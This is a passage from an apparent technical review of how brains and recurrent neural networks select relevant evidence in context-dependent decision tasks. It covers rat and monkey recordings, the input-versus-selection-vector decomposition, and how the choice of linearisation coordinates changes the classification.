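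Barbosa and colleagues could decode the relevant feature from the rats' medial prefrontal cortex, but not the irrelevant one, and the relevant feature appeared there later than in auditory cortex. Both results are close to what early gating predicts. They built a two-area model in which prefrontal cortex stores the context and sends it back to auditory cortex to control the gains. The model reproduces the recordings, but they didn't test the feedback in the animals, and they note that a third area, such as the thalamus, could control the gains instead.

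The rat results make selection in sensory cortex a serious possibility, but they don't show that it happens in the dots task, where irrelevant evidence clearly reached the monkeys' frontal cortex. The sound was also very short, so the rats had little evidence to add up over time. Because the rats had to act directly on relevant sounds, signals about the coming response could have contributed to the second axis, although Barbosa and colleagues used error trials to argue against this.

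The main contrary evidence is that firing in monkey A's middle temporal area didn't change consistently with context. This counts against a filter that turns down the motion signal at that stage. It is weaker evidence against the kind of selection Barbosa and colleagues describe, because their two groups of neurons changed their firing in opposite directions, and an average over both could show almost no effect. The motion signal could also change between the middle temporal area and the frontal eye field, and recordings from those two areas wouldn't reveal which stage had changed it.

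## The view that individuals mix several mechanisms

A context cue could change both the inputs and the recurrent dynamics, and different brains could rely on the two changes in different proportions. Pagan and colleagues developed a formula for the percentage that each mechanism contributes to a given solution of the task, then looked for differences among rats that had all learned the task well.

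### Splitting the effect of context

Take one stream of evidence, such as motion. A motion pulse has to move the state further along the choice axis when motion is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The lasting movement is $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$, so a network that solves the task must satisfy

$$\Delta(s\cdot\mathbf{i}) = s_{\text{rel}}\cdot\mathbf{i}_{\text{rel}} - s_{\text{irr}}\cdot\mathbf{i}_{\text{irr}} > 0.$$

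Let a bar denote the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. Then $s_{\text{rel}} = \bar{s} + \tfrac12\Delta s$ and $s_{\text{irr}} = \bar{s} - \tfrac12\Delta s$, and the same holds for $\mathbf{i}$. When these are multiplied out, the terms $\bar{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$ and $\tfrac14\Delta s\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}$ appear in both products and cancel, which leaves

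$$\Delta(s\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i} + \Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}.$$

The term $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}$ is input modulation, and $\Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$ is selection vector modulation. The identity is exact for changes of any size. A change in the input contributes only through its component along $\bar{s}$. For example, if $s = (1, 1)$ in both contexts, the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(101, -99)$ both move the total by 2.

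If the choice axis $\rho$ is the same in both contexts, $\Delta\mathbf{i}$ splits into a part parallel to it and a part orthogonal to it:

$$\Delta(s\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \underbrace{\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_\parallel}_{\text{direct input}} + \underbrace{\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_\perp}_{\text{indirect input}} + \underbrace{\Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}}_{\text{selection vector}}.$$

The direct term has a simple meaning. Since $\Delta\mathbf{i}_\parallel = (\rho\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i})\,\rho$ and $\bar{s}\cdot\rho = 1$, it equals $\rho\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}$. This is the difference between contexts in how far the pulse moves the state along the choice axis before any relaxation. The other two terms affect the position along that axis only as the state relaxes. (A choice axis that turned between contexts would add a fourth term.)

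*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* expresses the same split in terms of pathways. Suppose evidence reaches the running total directly with strength $a$, and also through a relay, with strength $b$ into the relay and $c$ out of it. The total effect is $a + bc$, and the difference between contexts is

$$\Delta(a + bc) = (\Delta a + \bar{c}\,\Delta b) + \bar{b}\,\Delta c.$$

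Changes in $a$ or $b$, where the evidence enters the circuit, count as input modulation, while a change in $c$, further along the pathway, counts as selection vector modulation. The two definitions gave the same percentages across a family of networks built to mix the mechanisms.

### A triangle of solutions

Dividing each of the three terms by their sum gives three shares that add up to 100%. Pagan and colleagues plot these shares as a point in a triangle. Networks that rely entirely on one mechanism are at the corners: direct input modulation at the top, selection vector modulation at the bottom left, and indirect input modulation at the bottom right. A point's height shows its share of direct input modulation. Networks that change only their inputs lie along the right edge. Published models occupy different parts of the triangle, though a model's position depends on the coordinates used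 to linearise it.

Pagan and colleagues show with examples that early gating can fall at different points in the triangle. Suppose the selection vector is $(1, 1)$ in both contexts and the irrelevant input is blocked completely. If the relevant input is $(1, 0)$, selection is entirely direct. If it is $(0, 1)$, selection is entirely indirect, and if it is $(1, 1)$, the two shares are equal. Each of these mixtures is also possible with a nonzero irrelevant input, so evidence against early gating doesn't exclude any part of the triangle.

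The percentages show how the difference in a pulse's effect is divided between the two changes, but not whether the network needs both. Suppose the selection vector is $(1, 1)$ when the evidence is relevant and $(1, 0)$ when it is irrelevant, while the input changes from $(0, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$. The effect of a pulse falls from 2 to 0, and the formula attributes half of the difference to each change, even though either change alone would have removed the whole effect.

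A share can also be negative. With $s = (1, 1)$ in both contexts, a relevant input of $(2, 0)$ and an irrelevant input of $(-1, 1)$ give a direct term of 3 and an indirect term of −1. The network solves the task, but its shares of 150% and −50% put it outside the triangle. The advantage of relevant over irrelevant evidence along the choice axis starts at 3 and shrinks to 2.

### Equal totals, different time courses

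Two small cases show what an experiment could detect. Both use the two-unit network, $x' = y$ and $y' = -y$, where $x$ is the position along the choice axis. The choice axis is $(1, 0)$ and the selection vector is $(1, 1)$ in both contexts. In the indirect case, which is the example from the discussion of input modulation, the irrelevant input is $(1, -1)$. In the direct case it is $(-1, 1)$.

| | Indirect | Direct |
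|---|---|---|
| Relevant input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Irrelevant input | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Change in input, $\Delta\mathbf{i}$ | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| $x(t)$ after a relevant pulse | $2 - e^{-t}$ | $2 - e^{-t}$ |
| $x(t)$ after an irrelevant pulse | $e^{-t}$ | $-e^{-t}$ |
| Difference between contexts | $2 - 2e^{-t}$ | 2 |
| Final positions | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

In the direct case, the irrelevant pulse pushes the state backwards by 1, and relaxation then returns it to 0. The difference between contexts is therefore 2 from the start. In the indirect case, the difference is 0 at first, 1.26 after one time constant and 1.90 after three.

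Selection vector modulation can produce the same slow curve, as in the earlier three-dimensional example. Measuring the position along the choice axis can therefore help determine a network's height in the triangle, but not whether a slow network is nearer the left or the right corner.

### The rats and the recordings

Pagan and colleagues designed their rat task to measure these responses. Each trial began with a one-second cue of sound and lights that indicated whether location or pitch mattered. The rat then kept its nose in a central port while it heard a 1.3-second train of tones, each 5 milliseconds long. The tones came at random times, averaging 40 per second, or about 52 per trial. Each came from the left or right speaker and had a frequency of 6.5 or 14 kilohertz.

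In the location context, the rat earned water by turning towards the side that had played more tones. In the pitch context, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The strengths of the location and pitch evidence varied independently. An automated procedure trained many rats in parallel, and most learned the task in two to five months. Each context lasted for at least 30 trials, and the trained rats adjusted within four trials of a change.

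The researchers analysed only sessions in which the rat chose correctly at least 70% of the time and its weighting of the relevant feature met a threshold of 0.7. To measure this weighting, they estimated how strongly each feature affected the rat's choices, calculated the relevant feature's share of the total weight, and averaged that share over the two contexts. A value of 0.5 would mean no selection, and 1 would mean that the rat ignored the irrelevant feature. Any differences in mechanism were therefore among animals that all selected the relevant evidence reasonably well.

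They recorded 3,495 putative single neurons from seven rats over 199 sessions. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, a region that may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. Each rat contributed between 54 and 2,047 neurons, and one rat supplied 59% of the total.

In three rats, the researchers also used light to silence the frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain, and found that accurate performance requires this region. This doesn't show that the selection happens there, because silencing a region that only stored the running total, or only prepared the turn, would also make the rats less accurate.

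The rats' population activity looked much like the monkeys'. Location and pitch evidence both clearly reached frontal cortex even when irrelevant, which counts against complete early gating. While the tones were playing, the choice signal moved along a nearly straight line that accounted for 73.3% of the variance associated with choice. It curved into a second dimension only later. Separate estimates of this choice axis in the two contexts were 1.6° apart on average. In six of the seven rats, the angle was no larger than expected by chance, based on shuffling the trials' context labels. A single choice axis, which the triangle depends on, is thus a reasonable assumption for these animals.

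### Measuring the response to a single pulse

A tone arrived every 25 milliseconds on average, so the responses to successive tones overlapped. Because the tones came at random but known times, Pagan and colleagues could use regression to separate them. Their model describes the firing rate of neuron $i$ as

$$r_i(t) = \beta^{\text{choice}}_i(t)\,\text{choice} + \beta^{\text{context}}_i(t)\,\text{context} + \beta^{\text{time}}_i(t) + \sum_p \sigma_p\, k_i(t - t_p).$$

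Here $t_p$ is the time of a pulse of evidence and $\sigma_p$ is +1 or −1, depending on the side the pulse favours. The kernel $k_i$ is the neuron's average response to the pulse over the next 650 milliseconds, in steps of 20 milliseconds. Every tone provides one pulse of location evidence and one of pitch evidence. The model has four kernels per neuron, one for each feature in each context.

The kernels of all neurons from one rat form a path through state space. The researchers projected this path onto the choice axis and subtracted the response to irrelevant pulses from the response to relevant ones. This difference is called the differential pulse response and corresponds to the "difference between contexts" row in the table above. They summarised its shape with a slope index, which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Direct modulation gives a slope of zero, while the two slow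 mechanisms give a positive slope.

The choice term could absorb some of the lasting effect of relevant pulses, because these pulses make the corresponding choice more likely. Pagan and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks built with known mixtures of mechanisms. The estimated responses matched the calculated ones, and the slope index changed steadily with the direct share.

The slope depends on response size and relaxation time as well as on the mixture. Doubling the size of a rising response doubles its slope, and faster relaxation makes the response level off sooner. For example, suppose a network has no direct modulation and its differential response is $2 - 2e^{-t/\tau}$. A line fitted to this response over 650 milliseconds has a slope of about 2.0 per second if $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, but only 0.5 if $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. A network with a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds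 would also have a slope of 0.5 if 73% of its modulation were direct. The slope index therefore reliably indicates the direct share only if the animals being compared have similar relaxation times and response sizes.

### Why the rats' choices should show the same difference

If the rat's choice depends on the position along the choice axis, slow selection should be detectable in behaviour, because selection is weakest for the last evidence before the decision. Under direct modulation, context changes the effect of even the last pulse.

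Let $D$ be the differential pulse response and $T$ the time at which the rat commits to a choice. A pulse at time $t$ has had $T - t$ to develop, so the difference that context makes to its influence on the choice should be proportional to

$$K(t) = D(T - t).$$

$K$ is $D$ reversed in time, so their slopes have opposite signs. In the indirect case, $K$ falls towards the end of the pulse train. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, it is almost 2 for a pulse near the start and 0.79 for a pulse 50 milliseconds before the decision. In the direct case, $K$ stays at 2 throughout. Across animals, a steeper rise in $D$, the neural measure, should go with a steeper fall in $K$, the behavioural one.

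To estimate $K$, the researchers divided the 1.3 seconds into 26 bins of 50 milliseconds and used logistic regression to give each bin a weight for how much its evidence influenced the rat's choices. These weights form a behavioural kernel. Subtracting the irrelevant-context kernel from the relevant-context kernel gives the differential behavioural kernel, and its best-fitting line gives a behavioural slope index.

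The prediction assumes that the response to a pulse doesn't depend on when the pulse arrives or on the evidence before it, and Pagan and colleagues report data that support this. It also assumes that the rat commits to a choice at a fixed time. A rat that usually decided early would give little weight to late pulses in either context, so its differential behavioural kernel would fall even if its selection were entirely direct. Variation in commitment time would probably weaken the predicted correlation, since there is no obvious reason for it to produce a matching change in the neural response to early pulses.

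The researchers measured a neural slope and a behavioural slope for both location and pitch in each of the seven recorded rats, giving 14 pairs. To keep the two measures independent, they calculated the neural slope from pulses in the first half of the train and the behavioural slope from pulses in the second half. The slopes were correlated in the predicted direction ($r = -0.73$, $P < 0.01$). For location alone and for pitch alone, the correlation was $r = -0.71$ ($P < 0.1$ in each case).

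This is the best evidence that the differences between rats are real. Noise in the neural recordings can make seven identical animals look different, but those differences wouldn't correspond to how the animals weighted a separate set of pulses.

### Differences between rats and within them

The neural slopes varied widely between rats. Some differential responses were nearly flat, while others rose gradually. None fell, so the rats showed no sign of a network in which relaxation works against a direct change in the input.

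The slopes also varied within rats. A rat's slope for location showed no apparent relationship to its slope for pitch, so the same rat could select one kind of evidence quickly and the other slowly. The theory allows this because each feature has its own effective input, and so its own position in the triangle. The behavioural kernels from a larger group of 18 rats also showed no apparent link between the two features.

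Because of this variation, the common practice of describing an average subject can mislead. Suppose half the animals in a group have the flat response, 2, and the other half have the rising response, $2 - 2e^{-t}$. The group average is $2 - e^{-t}$, which starts at 1 and rises to 2. This average looks like an even mixture of fast and slow selection, although no animal in the group mixes the two.

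### What fast and slow selection leave undecided

Pagan and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish a change in the recurrent dynamics from a change in the inputs. A flat differential response points to direct input modulation. A rising one could come from selection vector modulation, indirect input modulation or any combination of the two. Telling these apart requires estimating the selection vector in each context, which the researchers couldn't observe.

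The disagreement is therefore still unresolved for these rats. Their positions from left to right in the triangle are unknown, and Pagan and colleagues note that everything measured so far is consistent with rank-one networks, which, when described in terms of firing rates, can only change their inputs. At the other extreme, the slowest rats could be using only selection vector modulation, as Mante and colleagues proposed for the monkeys.

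In a seminar abstract, Pagan makes the stronger claim that each rat uses a different combination of mechanisms. The recordings support the narrower conclusion that the speed of selection differs between rats. Different mixtures of mechanisms are a natural explanation, but differences in relaxation time could also contribute. A rat with faster relaxation would have both a flatter neural response and a flatter behavioural kernel, so the correlation between the two measures doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

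The researchers consider that some recurrent dynamics may be too fast for their time resolution and so look like a change in the input. They argue that the speed of selection varied smoothly across rats, which suggests that the dynamics were slow enough to measure in most of them. This reasonably answers the concern about very fast dynamics, but it doesn't show that the measurable dynamics had the same time constant in every rat.

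### How much seven rats can establish

Seven rats are enough to show that a property varies, if the differences exceed the measurement error. They are too few to show how common each solution is, or whether rats form distinct groups or a continuum.

The measurement error is harder to judge for some rats than for others. Pagan and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling trials, which doesn't account for variation in which neurons were recorded. This probably matters little for the rat with 2,047 recorded neurons, but for the rat with 54, a different sample of neurons might have given a noticeably different slope.

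Pooling two brain regions adds some uncertainty. Five rats contributed neurons from the frontal orienting fields and the other two from medial prefrontal cortex, so a difference between regions could look like a difference between individuals. The researchers found no systematic difference in how the regions encoded the task, but only 210 neurons came from medial prefrontal cortex, so they could have missed a small one.

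The strength of the correlation is also less certain than its P value might suggest. If all 14 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.33, but each of the seven rats contributed two points, one for each feature. A rat's two features showed no apparent link, which makes it more reasonable to treat the points as independent, though a moderate link would be easy to miss with only seven rats. For either feature alone, the interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.09. The relationship is probably real, since it appeared in the predicted direction for both features.

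The behavioural evidence for individual differences is stronger. It comes from more animals, and the researchers required at least 120,000 valid trials from each rat without an implant. This evidence can't identify a mechanism by itself, because differences in when rats commit to a choice also change the shape of the kernels. Pagan and colleagues have put data from the study in a public archive, so other groups can check how much the slopes change under different analyses.

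Chang (2025), in *Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks*, later studied how the differences arise during learning by comparing rats with networks of different sizes. Networks with 100 units all learned in much the same way, whereas networks with 20 units varied about as much as the rats did in how fast they learned and the solutions they reached. The 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained had 100 units each and mostly ended up near the selection vector corner. Their similarity may therefore be partly due to their size, as well as to the training method.

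Almost all the networks in this comparison learned to accumulate evidence, by forming a line attractor, before they learned to select the relevant feature. The rats learned in a similar order. In *Learning flexible decision-making in rat model of Fragile X syndrome*, Chang (2026) also found a consistent order in a large sample of previously trained rats, although individuals learned at very different speeds. Rats varied widely as they learned the task, whether or not they had the Fragile X mutation. If accumulation usually comes first, individuals may start with similar integrators and diverge when they learn to use the context. Testing this would require neural recordings during training.

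## Why the choice of linearisation changes the answer

A network's position in the triangle depends on whether the linearised equations describe its units' activations (their net inputs) or their firing rates (their outputs). Mante and colleagues used activations. Because their network received its evidence through fixed weights, their analysis could not have found input modulation. Pagan and colleagues, who include Mante and Sussillo, point out that this was not appreciated in 2013, and they repeated the analysis using firing rates.

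### Two equations for the same network

Let $W$ be the matrix of connection weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of gains, with $D_{kk} = h'(x_k^*)$. In this section, $\mathbf{i}$ is the raw input, the amount a stimulus adds to each unit's net input before any gain applies.

Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after*, derive both linearisations for networks that update in discrete steps. The derivation in continuous time is nearly the same. Near a fixed point, a small change $x$ in the activations changes the firing rates by about $Dx$. The standard RNN equation then becomes

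$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + WDx + \mathbf{i}.$$

Write $r = Dx$ for the change in firing rates. Within one context $D$ is constant, so multiplying the whole equation by $D$ from the left gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + DWr + D\mathbf{i}.$$

The two equations therefore describe the same path. Multiplying each activation by its unit's gain converts one into the other.

However, the gains appear in different places. In $WD$, a unit's gain scales its outgoing connections, and the effective input $\mathbf{i}$ contains no gain. In $DW$, a unit's gain scales both its incoming connections and its external input. A context cue affects the linearised dynamics only by changing $D$, so it can change the effective input in firing rates but not in activations.

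The eigenvectors convert in a similar way. If $s_r$ is the selection vector in firing rates, then $s_r^{T}DW = s_r^{T}$. Multiplying by $D$ from the right gives $(s_r^{T}D)\,WD = s_r^{T}D$, so the selection vector in activations is $s_x = Ds_r$. The same reasoning gives $\rho_r = D\rho_x$ for the choice axes. It follows that

$$s_x\cdot\mathbf{i} = (Ds_r)\cdot\mathbf{i} = s_r\cdot(D\mathbf{i}).$$

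The lasting effect of a pulse is the same in both descriptions. (If both choice axes have length 1, its two numerical values differ by a conversion factor, $|D\rho_x|$, because one is a distance in firing rates and the other in activations.) The gain matrix counts as part of the selection vector on the left of this equation and of the effective input on the right.

### A three-unit example

Let $W = \alpha\beta^{T}$ with $\alpha = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\beta = (1, 1, 1)$, so that

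$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Motion evidence enters unit 1 and colour evidence enters unit 2. Both units drive unit 3, which excites itself with weight 1 and stores the total. The gains are $(1, 0.1, 1)$ in the motion context and $(0.1, 1, 1)$ in the colour context, as they would be if each cue pushed the irrelevant unit onto a flatter part of its response curve.

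In firing rates, the recurrent dynamics are the same in both contexts. The only non-zero row of $W$ belongs to unit 3, whose gain is always 1, so $DW = W$. A motion pulse, $\mathbf{i} = (1, 0, 0)$, produces an effective input of $(1, 0, 0)$ in the motion context and $(0.1, 0, 0)$ in the colour context. In activations, the pulse produces the same effective input in both contexts, but unit 1's connection to unit 3 is ten times weaker in the colour context.

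| | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates: effective motion input | (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| Firing rates: selection vector | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Activations: effective motion input | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Activations: selection vector | (1, 0.1, 1) | (0.1, 1, 1) |
| Lasting movement along the choice axis, in either | 1 | 0.1 |

The choice axis is $(0, 0, 1)$ throughout. The total follows $1 - e^{-t}$ in the motion context and a tenth of that in the colour context, whichever equation one solves.

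The formula splits the effect of context, which here is a difference of 0.9. If we linearise in firing rates, all of this difference comes from $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i} = (1, 1, 1)\cdot(0.9, 0, 0)$. This change in the input is orthogonal to the choice axis, so the network is at the bottom right corner of the triangle, with 100% indirect input modulation. If we linearise in activations, all of the difference comes from $\Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}} = (0.9, -0.9, 0)\cdot(1, 0, 0)$, which puts the same network at the bottom left corner, with 100% selection vector modulation.

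The descriptions differ about unit 1. Its activation after a motion pulse is $e^{-t}$ in both contexts, but its firing rate is ten times lower in the colour context. If activation corresponds roughly to a neuron's membrane potential, as modellers usually assume, an electrode inside the cell would record irrelevant motion at full strength, while one that counts spikes would record a tenth of it.

### Why a rank-one network cannot turn its selection vector

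The example has a connection matrix of rank one, and its fixed selection vector in firing rates is a general property of such networks. For any $W = \alpha\beta^{T}$,

$$DW = (D\alpha)\,\beta^{T}.$$

Multiplying the linearised matrix by $\beta^{T}$ from the left gives

$$\beta^{T}(-I + DW) = (\beta\cdot D\alpha - 1)\,\beta^{T}.$$

So $\beta$ is a left eigenvector whatever the gains are, and its eigenvalue is zero when $\beta\cdot D\alpha = 1$, the condition for a line attractor. Any change in firing rates orthogonal to $\beta$ produces no feedback and decays with eigenvalue −1, so there is only one zero eigenvalue and the selection vector must point along $\beta$. Context can change the effective input $D\mathbf{i}$ and the choice axis $D\alpha$, but not the direction of the selection vector.

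Changing the length of the selection vector can't favour motion over colour, because it scales the effect of both by the same factor. With a choice axis of length 1, the condition $s\cdot\rho = 1$ gives $s = |D\alpha|\,\beta$, as *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also derives, so the length could in principle vary with context through $|D\alpha|$. But it can't vary if the choice axis points the same way in both contexts. $D\alpha$ in one context is then a multiple of $D\alpha$ in the other, and since $\beta\cdot D\alpha = 1$ in both, the multiple must be 1.

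In activations, the roles are reversed. Here $WD = \alpha\,(D\beta)^{T}$, so the choice axis $\alpha$ is fixed and the selection vector $D\beta$ changes direction with the gains. Pagan and colleagues conclude that 100% selection vector modulation in activations results from the type of analysis and cannot be used to infer the type of network.

Trained networks behave as the proof requires. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms* reports on 100 rank-one networks of 512 units each, trained on a version of the rats' task and linearised in firing rates. Their selection vectors kept the same direction in both contexts. The effective inputs changed direction, overlapping strongly with the selection vector when relevant and only weakly when irrelevant. The equations defining these networks used activations, so researchers can define a network in one set of coordinates and analyse it in another.

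### A thousand retrained networks

The 2013 analysis would have found 100% selection vector modulation in any such network, so it could not show whether trained networks favour that mechanism. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights and linearised them in terms of firing rates, which made it possible to detect input modulation.

Each network had 100 units with a tanh nonlinearity, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. It received two streams of evidence through fixed weights and two context signals. Its choice was the sign of a linear readout of the firing rates at 1.3 seconds. Each network was trained on 120,000 batches of 256 trials, or about 31 million trials, and all the networks learned to do the task accurately.

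Every network had an approximate line attractor in each context. The researchers linearised at the fixed point where the output was closest to zero, which is where the network is nearest to switching between choices, and found similar results at other fixed points. They calculated the shares of the three mechanisms from the choice axis, the two selection vectors and the two effective inputs.

The networks clustered most densely near the selection vector corner. This supports the 2013 claim about trained networks better than the original analysis did, because the result could have come out differently. These were new networks trained on the rats' task, so the result doesn't establish where the 2013 network would fall if analysed in firing rates.

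The clustering also depends on how the networks are trained. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms* analyses 3,892 trained full-rank networks, again in firing rates, and the share of selection vector modulation varied widely among them. Stronger penalties on large weights produced connection matrices closer to rank one, and networks with such matrices relied less on the selection vector. So a tendency among trained networks is good evidence about brains only if the training resembles whatever shaped the brain's connections.

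Using firing-rate coordinates, Pagan and colleagues could also construct networks at any chosen point in the triangle. They kept a trained network's recurrent connections and gains and replaced its input weights. This works because each of the three terms is a linear function of the input weights. The task and the RNN equations therefore permit the whole range of mechanisms, even though training usually produces networks in one corner of the triangle.

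### Where the published models fall

Pagan and colleagues use the firing-rate linearisation to place the main published models in the triangle.

| Model | Position | What context changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one networks of Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues | Right edge, at any height | The effective inputs |
| Idealised latent circuit of Langdon and Engel | Bottom right corner | The effective inputs to nodes that feed the choice nodes |
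| Recurrent network of Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield | Middle of the left edge | The effective inputs and the recurrent dynamics equally |
| Trained network of Mante and colleagues | Bottom left corner | The selection vector |

The proof puts the rank-one networks on the right edge, and Langdon and Engel's circuit is in the same corner as the three-unit example.

Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield presented their network alongside work on feedforward networks, which don't accumulate evidence. It has four unconnected units, one for each direction of motion and one for each colour. Each unit excites itself with weight 1, which makes it a line attractor by itself. The colour cue inhibits the two motion units until they fall below their firing threshold, and the motion cue does the same to the colour units.

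A unit of this kind obeys $r' = -r + gr + g\,\mathbf{i}$, where the gain $g$ is 1 above threshold and 0 below it. When the unit's evidence is relevant, a unit pulse has an effective input of 1 and the unit's entry in the selection vector is 1. When the evidence is irrelevant, both are 0. The formula splits the difference between contexts into $\tfrac12\times 1 + 1\times\tfrac12$, so half is input modulation and half is selection vector modulation. The input half is direct because the evidence goes straight to the unit that stores it. Placing this model in the triangle requires some interpretation, because the triangle relies on both contexts sharing one choice axis, whereas here different units store the total in each context.

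The figure of 100% for the 2013 network comes from the activation analysis, which gives the same figure for every network of this type. Judging by the retrained networks, the 2013 network is probably near the corner in firing rates, but not necessarily exactly at it.

In activations, this map would be useless. All four models have fixed input weights, so they would all sit at the bottom left corner.

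### A property of the network or of the description

The two descriptions predict the same path and the same final total, so the mechanism is partly a matter of convention. The lasting effect of a pulse is a property of the network, but how that effect is divided between $s$ and $\mathbf{i}$ depends on the coordinates.

An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect the split between selection vector modulation and input modulation if it is the same in both contexts. Suppose we replace the firing rates $r$ with new variables $z = Tr$, where $T$ is such a matrix. The effective input becomes $T\mathbf{i}$ and the selection vector becomes $(T^{-1})^{T}s$. The matrices cancel in $\Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$ and in $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}$, so the split doesn't change. Activations and firing rates give different splits because the matrix that converts between them, $D$, depends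 on context.

The split between direct and indirect input modulation is more fragile because it depends on which directions are perpendicular, and even a fixed rescaling of some units can change that. For example, if the choice axis points along $(1, 1)$ and the input changes by $(1, -1)$, the change is entirely indirect. Doubling the scale of the first unit turns these into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are no longer perpendicular, so part of the change now counts as direct. Normalising each neuron's firing rate before the analysis may therefore change the answer.

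Certain units in the network change their gain with context. In activation coordinates, every such change appears as a change in the recurrent dynamics. Firing-rate coordinates separate gain changes at the units where the evidence enters from those further along the pathway, as the pathway formula did.

Adding a relay unit to the three-unit network illustrates this. Motion evidence first enters the relay, which has a gain of 1 in both contexts and drives unit 1 with weight 1. A motion pulse still moves the total by 1 or 0.1, depending on the context. When the network is linearised in firing rates, the effective input is now the same in both contexts, and the relay's entry in the selection vector changes from 1 to 0.1. The relay therefore moves the network from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, because the gain change now happens one step further along the pathway. When the network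 is linearised in activations, it is at the bottom left corner with or without the relay. The network with the relay has rank two, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

This is a good reason to prefer firing rates, since the label then carries information about the wiring. But the label still depends on where one draws the boundary of the circuit. If units 1 and 2 in the original example were in sensory cortex and only unit 3 were in the frontal eye field, the frontal circuit would receive a weaker input in the irrelevant context while its own dynamics stayed the same, which an anatomist would call early gating. A percentage calculated for a whole model therefore can't show which brain area does the selecting unless the model specifies which units belong to which area.

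Firing rates are also the practical choice. The electrodes in the monkey and rat experiments recorded spikes, so a model's choice axis and input directions can be compared with the data only if they are in firing rates. Neurons communicate mostly through spikes, and in these models the output is a weighted sum of firing rates. Activations would be the natural coordinates for recordings of membrane potential, which might still show irrelevant evidence in a neuron that had nearly stopped transmitting it. At a gain of exactly zero, that evidence would be present in the activation but absent from the firing rate, so it could not be recovered from the spikes.

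However, linearising the firing rates rules out selection vector modulation in rank-one networks, just as linearising the activations rules out input modulation in networks with fixed input weights. The restriction on rank-one networks comes from their connectivity, so it doesn't apply to other networks.

In earlier work on sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had already separated the two kinds of change. They calculated one matrix for how the network's next state depends on its current state and another for how it depends on the incoming word. They found that a word such as "not" or "extremely" pushes the state off the line attractor, to a region where the network responds differently to the next word. To find such words, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input matrix. The words with large effects included familiar negators and intensifiers.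 In networks trained on a small artificial language, the changed input matrix accurately predicted the modified effect of the next word, and removing the relevant part of that word's input removed the modification. So "not" changes the effective input of "bad" in these networks, at least when one describes them by their hidden state.

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes selection without using this division. It analyses a trained context-dependent network through the directions in which its activity moves when each input changes slightly, and compares these with the leading right singular vector of the weight matrix, which is the pattern of activity that the connections amplify most. At first, both inputs' directions were partly aligned with that pattern. The relevant input's direction then became more aligned with it, and the irrelevant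 input's direction became less aligned. This account follows how the representation of the inputs changes over time, whereas the triangle summarises each context with one selection vector and one effective input per stream.

Agreeing to use firing rates would settle how to classify a network whose connections are known, but not what happens in the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear models directly to the recorded responses, without converting between activations and firing rates, and found that changed dynamics and changed inputs explained the responses equally well.

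## Whether averaged recordings can identify the mechanism

The equal fit matters because the 2013 case for the selection vector rested on the similarity between the monkeys' averaged paths and those of a trained network that selected through its recurrent dynamics. If networks that select through their inputs produce the same paths, this similarity cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms. Two groups have checked this, one by building networks with known mechanisms and the other by fitting models to the monkey recordings.

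### Networks built to use a chosen mechanism

Pagan and colleagues built their networks by replacing the input weights of a trained RNN. Let $w$ be the new weights for one stream of evidence, so that the effective input in firing rates is $Dw$, where $D$ is the gain matrix. A diagonal matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other, so each of the three terms in the formula for selection becomes the product of $w$ with a fixed vector:

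$$\Delta s\cdot(\bar{D}w) = w\cdot(\bar{D}\,\Delta s)\qquad\text{(selection vector)}$$

$$\rho\cdot(\Delta D\,w) = w\cdot(\Delta D\,\rho)\qquad\text{(direct input)}$$

$$\bar{s}_\perp\cdot(\Delta D\,w) = w\cdot(\Delta D\,\bar{s}_\perp)\qquad\text{(indirect input)}$$

Every term on the right except $w$ comes from the trained network. For a network to select entirely through its selection vector, its weights must make the top product positive and the other two zero. They must also satisfy $w\cdot(D_{\text{irr}}\,s_{\text{irr}}) = 0$, so that an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect. With only three equations in 100 unknowns, there is ample freedom to find a solution. To find such weights, the researchers took the vector $\bar{D}\,\Delta s$ and used the Gram-Schmidt process to remove its components along the three unwanted directions.

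The other two corners of the triangle work the same way, and adding corner solutions gives a mixture. Each stream has its own weights, so one network can use different mechanisms for location and pitch. The line attractors and selection vectors stay the same throughout.

Networks with 0 to 100% direct input modulation all did the task, and their choices depended on the evidence much as the rats' did. Their averaged paths also looked like those of the rats and monkeys, wherever the networks were in the triangle. Selection vector modulation is therefore not needed to produce the arcs and the stable choice axis.

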